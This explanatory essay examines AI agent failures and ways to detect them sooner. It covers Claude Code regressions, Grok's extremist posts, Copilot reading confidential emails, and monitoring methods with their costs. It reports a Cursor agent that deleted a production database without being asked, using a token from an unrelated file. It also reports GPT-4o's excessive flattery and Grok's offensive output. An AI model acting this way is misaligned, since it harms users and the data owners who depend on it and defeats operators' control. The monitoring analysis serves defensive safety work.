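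Averaging over all users would also have hidden much of the damage. If the bug affected 10% of sessions and lowered their success rate from 80% to 60%, the overall rate would fall only from 80% to 78%. By the formula for comparing two versions, an engineer testing a random mix of sessions would need about 6,500 runs of each version to detect the effect reliably, compared with about 80 if they knew to test only sessions resumed after an hour. Repeated runs of a test suite with no idle sessions would never reveal the bug.

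The timing could also mislead an investigator. The lower effort setting and the bug overlapped for 12 days. Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April, but the bug remained for another three days, so some users would still have had problems. Someone watching complaints could have concluded that the setting had not contributed. The length limit arrived six days after the bug was gone, but to a user the new decline would have looked like the old one continuing.

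The detection delay was short for the lower effort setting if it ended when Anthropic first received complaints, but it lasted weeks if it ended only when Anthropic recognised the complaints as evidence of a fault. The second measure is more useful because a company can't act on a warning it mistakes for noise.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had a similar problem at a lower level. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the computers that run the company's models. Such faults are another cause of behavioural drift, and customers can't control or even see them, since the model's name, the model itself and the customer's prompt can all stay the same.

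The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

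Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users because each person sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, each independently of the others, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the errors were not independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later ones in the same conversation tended to go there too. As a result, some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

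The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong in the answer. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply. The fault affected three models, and Anthropic fixed it on 2 September.

In the third case, a repair exposed a hidden fault. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed what it believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether this bug appeared depended on how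 many requests the computer was processing together and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change, which seemed routine. Anthropic began releasing a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after the misrouting started, and finished releasing it on its own platform by 16 September. The company announced on 12 September, in *Model output quality* (2025) on its status page, that it had found the root causes. It does not report a financial cost.

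Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says these checks failed because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a bad step. Privacy controls that protect customers also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faulty replies harder to find.

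The company promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters. These measures address faults in the servers, whereas the 2026 problems were in Claude Code.

### Retired instructions and posts on X

In the cases so far, a change made a system worse more or less by itself, but in July 2025 a change to Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused harm in combination with text from other people. Grok replies when somebody tags it in a post on the social network X, and it reads the surrounding thread to do so. On 8 July it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, according to Jewish Insider, suggested ways to break into a user's house and sexually assault him.

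xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025) explains that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added a set of retired instructions to the prompt. To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations, and it blamed three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread with extremist posts, Grok then followed their tone.

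The old instructions were part of the harness, and the accident that restored them was an abrupt case of behavioural drift. Only the thread was a data source, so this was not strictly a combined-source failure. It resembles one because the old instructions would have done little harm in a friendly thread, and extremist posts had existed on X before the update.

xAI says that it normally tests a new model alone and then again as part of Grok, with the prompt, the tools and a range of simulated X users. It doesn't say whether it ran those tests on this update, which changed code outside the model. A check that compared the final prompt with the approved one would have revealed the extra lines whatever Grok went on to write.

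xAI's staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, and the company switched Grok off on X at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update. The detection delay was therefore at most 13 hours, but Grok then stayed online for at least three more. On the day itself, xAI's statement credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports.

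Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a competing explanation. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. She also thinks Grok's training probably played a role. In a letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said that the model itself was unaffected. The outburst came within hours of the 7 July update, which supports xAI's account, but both sets of instructions encouraged similar behaviour and could have worked together. xAI has described its ablations but has not published the results, which would help to settle the question.

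The documented consequences were political. Members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation, and a group of House Democrats questioned a $200 million contract with xAI that the Pentagon announced days after the incident. xAI doesn't say how many posts Grok wrote or how many people saw them. The company deleted the old instructions and replayed the threads that had caused trouble. It also promised to test more before release, improve its monitoring, and publish the bot's system prompt.

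### Confidential emails in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's emails and documents. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a data-loss policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot summarised some of these emails anyway. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to a service notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

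Customers noticed the Copilot Chat bug before Microsoft did. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* dates their first reports to 21 January and Microsoft's notice to 3 February, 13 days later. The radio station WFMD says the bug began on 21 January, but the other accounts say it was discovered that day. Microsoft has not published a starting date, so the detection delay is unknown. Microsoft fixed the bug with a configuration update, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* criticised the company for not disclosing how many customers were affected.

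The harm may have been limited. In a statement that WFMD published, Microsoft said the user had written the emails and kept them in their own folders, so Copilot would normally have shown people their own words. Even so, a company's policy had failed, and the user might have pasted the summary into a message to someone else.

One labelled email was enough to cause this failure, so it was not a combined-source failure. It does expose a weakness in the remedy Lahjouji and Colaco favoured, which uses labels to control where information may go. Labels protect data only if they are enforced on every path to it, and here they were not enforced in two folders. Placing a labelled email in each folder and asking Copilot about it would have revealed the gap, but no public account describes what Microsoft had tested.

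### A credential in an unrelated file

The clearest case of data sources combining unexpectedly comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

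The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. For that it needed an API token, a credential that lets a program act on an account, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, which held live data, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

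The loss required both the mismatch, which gave the agent a reason to delete something, and the token, which had done no damage in its file but gave the agent the power to delete. The incident also fits the boundary that Cao and colleagues describe, since the agent used data and a tool that its task did not authorise.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote what he calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken and saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, and the trace is better, because a model asked such a question writes a plausible account from the text in its context, which may not match what led to the action. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code. Deleting a volume at a hosting company breaks the spirit of that rule but arguably not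 its wording.

Unlike the other failures, this one was obvious almost at once. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. The most recent backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers of the rental firms arrived to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

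Crane expected permanent losses, but Railway recovered the data by 27 April, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The known harm is therefore several days of disruption and manual work. Published summaries can miss such corrections. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary of press articles, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Thirty hours is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and his customers were already working from the old backup by then.

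Railway gave its own version through Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree that the agent used a token with far too much power and that the deletion took effect immediately. They disagree about the background:

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token permissions | Customers can't restrict tokens | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious |
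| Backups | Deleted along with the volume | Looked unavailable to the customer, and Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere |

Crane and Abdelwahab may both be partly right about tokens. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, which could have protected the live data. But Crane needed a token that could only manage domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token like that.

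Railway had already encountered the underlying problem, which was that customers could recover a deleted volume for 48 hours only if they had deleted it through the website and not with a program. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee confirmed this limit and said that the same command deletes data permanently. Railway regarded this as documented behaviour rather than a fault.

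After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour period to deletions by programs, delayed the deletion of backups in the same way, and said it would make the choice of token clearer. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. With the delay, an agent can still order a deletion, but a person who notices within 48 hours can reverse it.

Another widely cited event is hard to classify. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) mention that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026, but they don't explain how. An employee may have acted on wrong advice from the agent, but that would count as a combined-source failure only if the advice had come from joining sources that were each correct. There is also no sign that the agent's behaviour had changed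 over time.

### Which failures become reports

Seven of these failures have a known start and a known repair. They lasted very different lengths of time:

| Failure | Time from release to repair | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's retired instructions | 16 hours | Praise for Hitler in public posts |
| Claude Code's length limit | 4 days | Slightly worse code |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | About 5 days | Excessive flattery |
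| Misplaced characters in Claude's replies | 8 days | Thai or Chinese in an English answer |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 days | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | 30 days until the first fix | Worse answers for some users |
| Claude Code's lower effort setting | 34 days | Less thorough work |

One post from Grok was enough to prove that something had gone wrong, but a forgetful coding session could be chance, so it took many of them to show that there was a fault. The length limit was an exception because Anthropic was already investigating complaints about its earlier changes when it introduced the limit. Without that investigation, the 3% drop might have lasted much longer.

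Companies may never report the least visible failures. Suppose companies have 100 failures, 50 of which users can easily see. If companies publish reports on 40% of the visible failures and 2% of the others, readers will find 20 reports on visible failures and one on a hidden failure. They might conclude that users notice nearly every failure, when users missed half of them. The refund agent's overpayments would be among the hidden failures.

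Publicity also depends on who the users are. Programmers who rely on Claude Code every day can compare notes online and analyse their own session files. A company whose agent processes invoices has no such community of users, and it can correct any error it finds without telling anyone. PocketOS is a small company, but its case became known because its founder wanted other Railway customers to hear about it. Because some failures may go unreported, the month-long delays in the table are not an upper limit. In Wu's record, which did not depend on public complaints, one failure lasted 60 days.

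Like Wu's collection, these reports leave out the problems that tests caught in time. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its report, but it doesn't say how many candidate versions its tests stopped.

A company that writes an incident report chooses which causes to emphasise. xAI stressed that the fault was outside its model, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand. Outsiders can't verify either statement, though both may be true. The main points of the PocketOS case are better supported because Crane and Railway agreed about the token, the command and the lack of a chance to undo it, even though each had reasons to blame the other.

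## Which monitoring and evaluation practices find problems earlier

User complaints exposed most of the failures described in developers' incident reports, often after days or weeks. Companies can try to find such problems sooner by testing the agent before release, monitoring it during rollout, or checking it in daily use. The table shows the earliest point at which each practice could reveal a failure.

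| Practice | What it can catch | How soon | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad evaluation suite | Errors on the tasks and conditions it includes | Before release | Building and scoring tasks | Developers' accounts of what narrow suites missed |
| Removing prompt lines one at a time | Side effects of an instruction | Before release | Thousands of runs | Two developers found causes this way, after release |
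| Testing changes and sources together | Harm that needs a combination | Before release | Number of combinations | Incident reports and experiments |
| Gradual rollout with a waiting period | Faults that appear in real use and affect a measured outcome | Hours to weeks | Slower releases | Mixed: small trials at two developers missed faults |
| Rerunning held-back tasks | Changes in the model, prompt or memory | Next scheduled run | Runs, and upkeep of the answers | Researchers' repeated tests of ChatGPT |
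| Checking the trace for required steps | Skipped or reordered steps | Before the action | Writing the rules | One audit of past sessions, and proposals |
| Recording the sources behind each action | Which actions a bad record affected | Once someone suspects the record | Storage and privacy | Proposals |
| Outcome measures, such as money moved | Shifts in the chosen quantity | Days to weeks | Low if accounts exist | Calculation |
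| Scheduled human reading | Anything the reader recognises as wrong | Next reading | Staff time | One operator's record |
| User reports | Harm that users can see and dislike | Days to weeks | Sorting real faults from noise | Most incident reports |
| LLM comparison of two periods | Differences that nobody had listed | Next comparison | False leads | No trial on an agent |

None of this evidence comes from running the same agent with and without a practice and comparing how long its failures lasted.

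### Before release

An evaluation suite finds a fault only if one of its tasks triggers the fault and the scoring detects it. A much larger suite would still have missed the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning if none of its test sessions sat idle. A shop that expands its suite should vary the conditions as well as the requests. It could replay 300 old refund claims on the exact build that customers will get, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the agent's current notes.

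Many teams have no test suite to expand. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilot for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Fifteen had no set of test tasks with expected answers. Of the other five, four built theirs from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Two of the 20 teams described spending months collecting and labelling data.

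Removing prompt lines one at a time can reveal a harmful combination that testing each new line separately would miss. Suppose instructions A and B are harmless apart but together lower the success rate from 80% to 70%. Both pass when the team adds each one alone to the old prompt, but removing either from the finished prompt restores the 80%. This matters for cases like the length limit in Claude Code, which Anthropic says caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. However, if A and B each cause the same harm alone, removing one changes nothing because the other remains.

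Testing each part of a release separately takes many runs. Detecting a three-point difference can take about 870 paired tasks, so removing each line of a 40-line prompt in turn would take 34,800 runs, plus 870 with the full prompt. A team can reduce the number of runs by testing the finished release first and separating its parts only if the score falls. With five changes, the team would run the suite once, or six times if it then removes each change in turn. Testing every subset of the changes would take 32 runs of the suite.

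The team can treat data sources the same way. With nine sources, it can test the agent with all of them and then with each one removed in turn, which takes ten runs of the suite instead of the 511 needed to test every combination. This could reveal, for example, that the false overcharges would return if a table of card currencies became unavailable. The tests would still miss errors that appear only when two sources are missing.

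### During release

A gradual rollout limits the harm from problems the tests missed. Suppose the shop gives a new version to a random 5% of customers, so it handles 50 of the 1,000 weekly refunds. If the new version pays $12 too much on average, the gap between the two groups after one week is about 2.8 standard errors, and the shop has about an 80% chance of detecting it. By then the shop has lost $600, compared with $12,000 under a full release. Both groups file their claims in the same week, so the holiday season cannot explain the difference.

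Some faults take time to appear. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic now plans "soak periods", in which a release stays at a limited stage for a set time before it reaches more users. The period must be long enough for the fault to show. An hour would have been too short to catch a bug that began after an hour of idleness, and even a week may be too short to catch a problem in an agent that slowly fills its memory with bad examples.

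A small release also gives little protection against rare errors, since a week with 50 refunds will usually contain no such errors. The comparison helps only if the shop measures the right thing. OpenAI first gave its flattering version of GPT-4o to a small group, but the results it measured in that group looked good.

The shop can't gradually roll out a change that its model provider makes without notice. If the provider offers dated versions of the model, the shop can request one and then roll out the next version gradually. One team in Pan and colleagues' study kept older models running beside newer ones because upgrades could break its agent.

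### Checks on a running agent

Rerunning a fixed set of original tasks is the most direct test for behavioural drift, because the requests stay the same while everything else may change. The shop could replay 300 claims every Monday in a copy of the system that can't pay anyone. It would notice a large change in the provider's model within a week, as long as the change affected those claims. *RADE* recommends pairing the fixed set with a fresh one, since old claims can't show how the agent handles new kinds of request.

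If staff adjust the prompt until the agent passes these claims, its score will rise without it getting better at other claims, so the people who tune the agent should not use the test set. Someone must also update the expected answers when the shop changes its return policy. If every run starts with an empty memory, the test will not detect drift that comes from the agent's notes. Running it with and without a copy of those notes would separate that drift from drift with other causes.

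Checks on required steps can stop an error before it does harm. For example, the harness could block a payment until the trace contains a lookup of both currencies. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a more general version for coding agents. Before the agent carries out each step, a monitor adds the proposed step to a record of the run and checks the record for signs of drift. If it finds any, a separate component sends the agent guidance on how to correct it. The monitor uses fixed algorithms because a language model might give different results for the same run, adding to the variation in the agent's own behavior.

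A trace check can also reveal a change that doesn't affect the results. *Recursive Governance* describes a hypothetical credit agent that keeps approving 73% of applications but starts approving them for different reasons. Monitoring the approval rate would miss this change, but a trace check might catch it if the agent consults different records or its written reasoning changes, although the paper acknowledges that written reasoning is only a proxy for how the model decides. Checking for required steps has a similar limit, because an agent can look up both currencies and then ignore them.

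Recording which sources were in the agent's context for each action mainly shortens the repair. If the shop logs the records and notes in context for every refund, it can find all the refunds that involved the mistaken note about an overcharge. The log also shows which combinations of sources occur in practice. Nine sources allow 502 combinations of two or more, and a reviewer could start with the few dozen that the agent actually uses.

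A record in an agent's context may not have influenced its action. One test is to rerun the decision without the record. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for tracing changes in an agent's actions to its memory, converts the agent's next decision into a structured format and uses a fixed program to compare the choice of tool, the details passed to the tool and the order of calls. It then assesses separately whether the change affected security or the task, because many changes in wording or order do no damage.

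Outcome measures, such as the weekly average refund for comparable claims, can reveal a problem even when nobody understands its cause, and the shop already has the figures in its accounts. Some outcomes arrive too late to give early warning. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval, and its team learns of errors through financial losses or delays for patients.

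### Looking for problems nobody has listed

All of these checks depend on someone choosing what to test or count. In Wu's earlier record of 22 incidents, a person reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures. Wu (2026) reports in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* that reading the output for half an hour a week kept finding more than the automated checks did for another two months.

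In one later case, reading the system's nightly report caught a problem that tests had missed. The report had begun to take nearly all its citations from a single month because the program sampled only one end of an archive. The fix came with 22 tests, which all passed. A reader then noticed that the citations still came from one month. The fix had moved the sample to the other end of the archive. The tests checked that the new code worked as designed, but none checked which months the user would see.

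Reading a random sample of outputs works best for finding common faults. If someone reads 50 random outputs each week, a fault that affects 5% of outputs has a 92% chance of appearing in that week's sample, while one that affects 0.1% has a 5% chance. The reader must also recognise the fault, and the currency refund looks correct to anyone who sees only the reply. The shop should therefore show the reader the source records too, and add some non-random cases, such as the largest refunds and any that used a new combination of sources.

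User reports are easy to collect, but they don't represent all users. A participant in the NIST workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues, expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A customer who is overpaid, for example, is unlikely to report the error. Reports are more useful when the harness attaches the version, the settings and the length of any idle period, because staff can then look for a fault within one group of sessions.

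A language model could also compare outputs from two periods. The shop might give it 100 replies from March and 100 from June and ask for possible differences, such as "June replies contain fewer questions". To check this suggestion, the shop would give a second judge 100 new replies without dates and have it sort them by month using only that feature. Guessing would get about 50 right, and a score of 65 would be three standard errors above that. A shop that tests many suggestions will still get some high scores by chance.

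The shop should also run a null test by giving the model two samples from March. This method might reveal things no one had thought to measure, but nobody in the studies and incident reports covered so far has tried it on an agent. Replies alone would also not reveal a refund of the wrong amount.

### Planting faults to test a monitor

When a monitor raises no alarms, either the system is healthy or the monitor doesn't work. A team can test the monitor by planting a fault it should catch. In a test copy of its system, the shop could give the refund agent an order in euros and a payment in dollars, without currency labels. If the currency check works, it raises an alarm. The shop then switches off the check and repeats the test. If an alarm still goes off, something other than the check is raising it. Wu calls this second step sabotage and applied it to each rule in an automated monitor.

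To test an alert, the team has to create the cause of the failure, because a simulated symptom can mislead. One alert in Wu's system was supposed to sound when no language model was available, but it searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert still passed its unit test because the test supplied the phrase. Making the models unavailable in a test copy of the system would have exposed the mistake. The audits that found this alert also found a log-verification program that would have reported "ok" if someone had deleted the whole log.

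Planted faults can measure human reviewers too. Suppose the shop adds 20 wrong refunds to a reviewer's queue, without paying them, and the reviewer catches 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, so if the reviewer also found 30 real errors, there were probably about

$$\frac{30}{0.6} = 50$$

With only 20 planted cases, the estimate is rough, and anything from about 37 to 83 would be plausible. It is also based on the assumption that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

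### Wu's automated observer

Wu tried to automate part of the weekly reading with an observer, a program that looks for believable false reports like the one about a crisis at Hugging Face. The observer runs once a day and has two layers. The first applies five fixed rules, which flag problems such as error codes in text meant for the user or strong claims that rest on a weak source. If a rule flags something, the second layer, an LLM judge, examines the text. The judge has to quote its evidence, and a program discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the text.

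Wu first labelled 24 past incidents. Only 3 were fully within reach of a program that reads outputs, and 5 were partly within reach. The other 16, such as a program that died quietly, had left nothing for it to read. Wu then tested the five rules, without the judge, on 14 texts:

| Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of false report | 6 of 6 |
| Legitimate reports | 0 of 4 |
| New kinds of false report | 0 of 4 |

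Wu had written the rules from those six incidents, so the rules were almost certain to catch them. Four legitimate reports are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 40% of such reports would still flag none of the four about 13% of the time.

The live trial began in shadow mode, where the observer records its verdicts but can't affect quality scores or alert anyone. On its first run, it wrongly flagged a repeated star rating as filler text. Wu corrected the rule, and the observer issued no verdicts over the next 26 days. Before reading the shadow data, Wu had set three conditions for letting the observer's verdicts take effect: no uncorrected pattern of false alarms, negligible cost on quiet days, and either a confirmed catch or a period without any verdicts. The observer met these conditions and switched to enforcing mode in late July 2026.

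The planned trial of enforcing mode was 14 days, and 12 of them produced usable data. The observer gave no verdicts. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{true alarms} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{0}{0}$$

There were no verdicts to classify over the 12 days, so precision is undefined, and Wu reports it that way. Fixing the analysis rules in advance made it harder to present those days as perfect precision. According to the paper's abstract, Wu fixed the rules before the enforcing period opened. In the body, the date is 31 July, a few days after the period began but before anyone read its data. The discrepancy did not affect the result because there were no verdicts.

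The trial shows that the observer didn't raise excessive alarms and cost almost nothing on quiet days. It didn't test the LLM judge, which never ran during those 12 days because no rule fired. By 5 October, another 56 daily runs had passed without a verdict from the judge. During that period, on 18 August, a person reading a nightly report noticed an invented credibility label and a social-media source with too high a rating. The existing rules couldn't detect either error, and Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

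The observer also failed silently ten times between its first deployment and the end of the trial. For five days it scanned three disabled jobs while its log recorded success. It labeled an intact report "truncated" because it had read only a sample that ended mid-word. For about two months, tests of the observer wrote invented failures into the real score history. On the first day of enforcement, the program added verdicts after it had prepared the scoring prompt, so they could not have changed the score. The observer also twice reported that a working filter was failing.

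People found these faults mainly by auditing the code, tracing data and doubting the observer's reports. The observer caught none of them in ordinary operation, although one of its comments gave a person the first hint of the disabled jobs. Wu found an eleventh fault in late September.

Wu concludes that the observer can take over the search for known problems while people look for new ones. In the six test cases, the evidence supports the claim about known problems. Wu and the AI model Claude built the system, labelled the incidents and reported the results, as in Wu's earlier study.

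### Nautilus Compass

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a detector for coding agents that needs no access to the model's internals. Its main result is an AUC of 0.92 on 100 hand-written prompts, of which fifty matched good practice, such as verifying a fix, and fifty matched known mistakes, such as putting a password in the code.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad prompt a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen prompt from the other group, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The test contains 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs with one prompt from each group, and the detector ranked about 2,300 of them correctly.

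To produce a score, the detector converts the user's prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with a set of example sentences, or anchors, that describe good and bad behaviour. It then compares the prompt $q$ with the closest three anchors of each type:

$$\text{drift}(q) = \text{similarity to good anchors} - \text{similarity to bad anchors}$$

A score below −0.032 or very high similarity to a single bad anchor triggers an alert. The agent receives the alert as extra text before it answers.

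The AUC of 0.92 probably overstates how well the detector would work elsewhere. It was 0.84 before Wang turned ten of the misclassified prompts into new bad anchors and tested again on the same 100 prompts. Wang acknowledges this problem and treats the result as an illustration of which design choices matter. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test leaves the results for later, so neither figure yet establishes how the detector performs on new prompts.

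A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. At its best threshold, the detector classified 84 of the 100 prompts correctly. If it were equally accurate on good and bad prompts, and 20 of 1,000 prompts in real use were bad, it would flag about 17 bad prompts and 157 good ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. Wang estimates that 80% of the false alarms in the company's sessions came from automatic system messages, which a simple filter can skip.

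The detector is more fundamentally limited in finding behavioural drift because it scores only the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. If the refund agent began to overpay on ordinary claims, the scores wouldn't change because the prompts would look the same.

Wang also tested whether the alerts improve models' behaviour. Six models answered 20 bad prompts with and without the alert text, and a seventh model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the four behaviours scored, refusing to invent past agreements improved from 0.800 to 0.871, which is significant at the 5% level but would not pass the usual correction for four tests. Resistance to destructive commands fell slightly, which could also be due to chance. Wang suggests that the alert may make such a command more prominent by repeating it.

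### What monitoring costs

Storing everything an agent reads and does can be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients, where it would be impractical to keep and process a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool result. They recommend recording less detail and concentrating on the riskiest agents. They also point to network security, where companies may log one packet in 1,000. That ratio would not suit a small shop, because it would keep the trace of only about one refund a week.

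An AI monitor requires extra computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced this overhead for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more computationally intensive one only on the few cases the first flagged. However, the second check never receives the problems the first one misses. If each catches 90% of the problems it receives, the pair catches 81%. In Wu's observer, the first layer caught none of the new kinds of false report, so the judge would not have received any of them. Sending a small random share of unflagged cases to the second check would help measure what the first one misses.

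At some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, an LLM judge rates its confidence in each response. Human experts review the uncertain ones. They also review a random sample of the confident ones to find cases where the judge was confident but wrong, which they would otherwise miss.

Logs also create the kind of privacy problem that monitoring is meant to prevent. If the refund agent's log copies each customer's orders, payments and messages into one file, anyone who reads it can infer the same private information as the agent. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The shop can reduce the risk by logging record numbers instead of contents and deleting traces after a fixed time, though this makes some faults harder to investigate. Rao and colleagues note that the law may also require consent before companies share logs that contain personal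 data, which matters when the provider and the shop each hold part of the evidence.

False alarms take up reviewers' time. If a check wrongly flags 5% of 1,000 weekly refunds and each review takes six minutes, staff spend five hours a week clearing correct payments. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day. Judging an agent's decision may also require specialist knowledge, and participants in the NIST workshops said that qualified staff were hard to hire. An alert also doesn't end the detection delay if nobody is responsible for it, and another participant said it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly.

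Two pieces of guidance suggest how to divide a limited monitoring budget. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the amount of monitoring on the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what the agent can do. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible. Srikumar and Nguyen likewise distinguish an agent that summarises meeting notes from one that runs compliance checks on a loan. Srikumar co-wrote both pieces, so their agreement is not independent support. Neither tests whether companies that follow the advice find failures sooner.

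By these criteria, the refund agent needs a check before each payment more than it needs a daily review of its tone. The shop could instead restrict the agent, for example with a payment limit. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that restrictions matter but argue that they work only against failures someone has predicted. Many monitors, including Wu's, have the same limitation.

### How common monitoring is, and what the law requires

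Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents. For systems in production or pilot use, 31 respondents said how they evaluate them, and they could choose several methods:

| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% |
| LLM judge | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |
| Both people and an LLM judge | 39% |

With 31 answers, the margin of error on the 74% would be about 15 points even in a random sample. This sample came largely from events and professional networks, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are from April to November 2025, when 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Human checking becomes harder as agents act more on their own. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code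 or move money, grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed described errors that grew with task complexity, especially when the agent combined different kinds of data. The teams often brought in a person in such cases. The survey doesn't show how many teams test combinations of sources before release or rerun old tasks afterwards.

Rao and colleagues drew on workshops and 87 papers to list obstacles to monitoring, but did not measure how common monitoring is. One obstacle is that reliable correct answers to compare outputs with often arrive late or not at all. Another is that logs are scattered across systems. Participants also reported a lack of standards to monitor against.

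European law will require monitoring for some agents. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. Companies that use a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and assessing people's credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 concerns only high-risk systems, so it takes practical effect on the same dates. A refund agent would probably fall outside these categories.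 For systems within them, the monitoring data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy and robustness, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for either.
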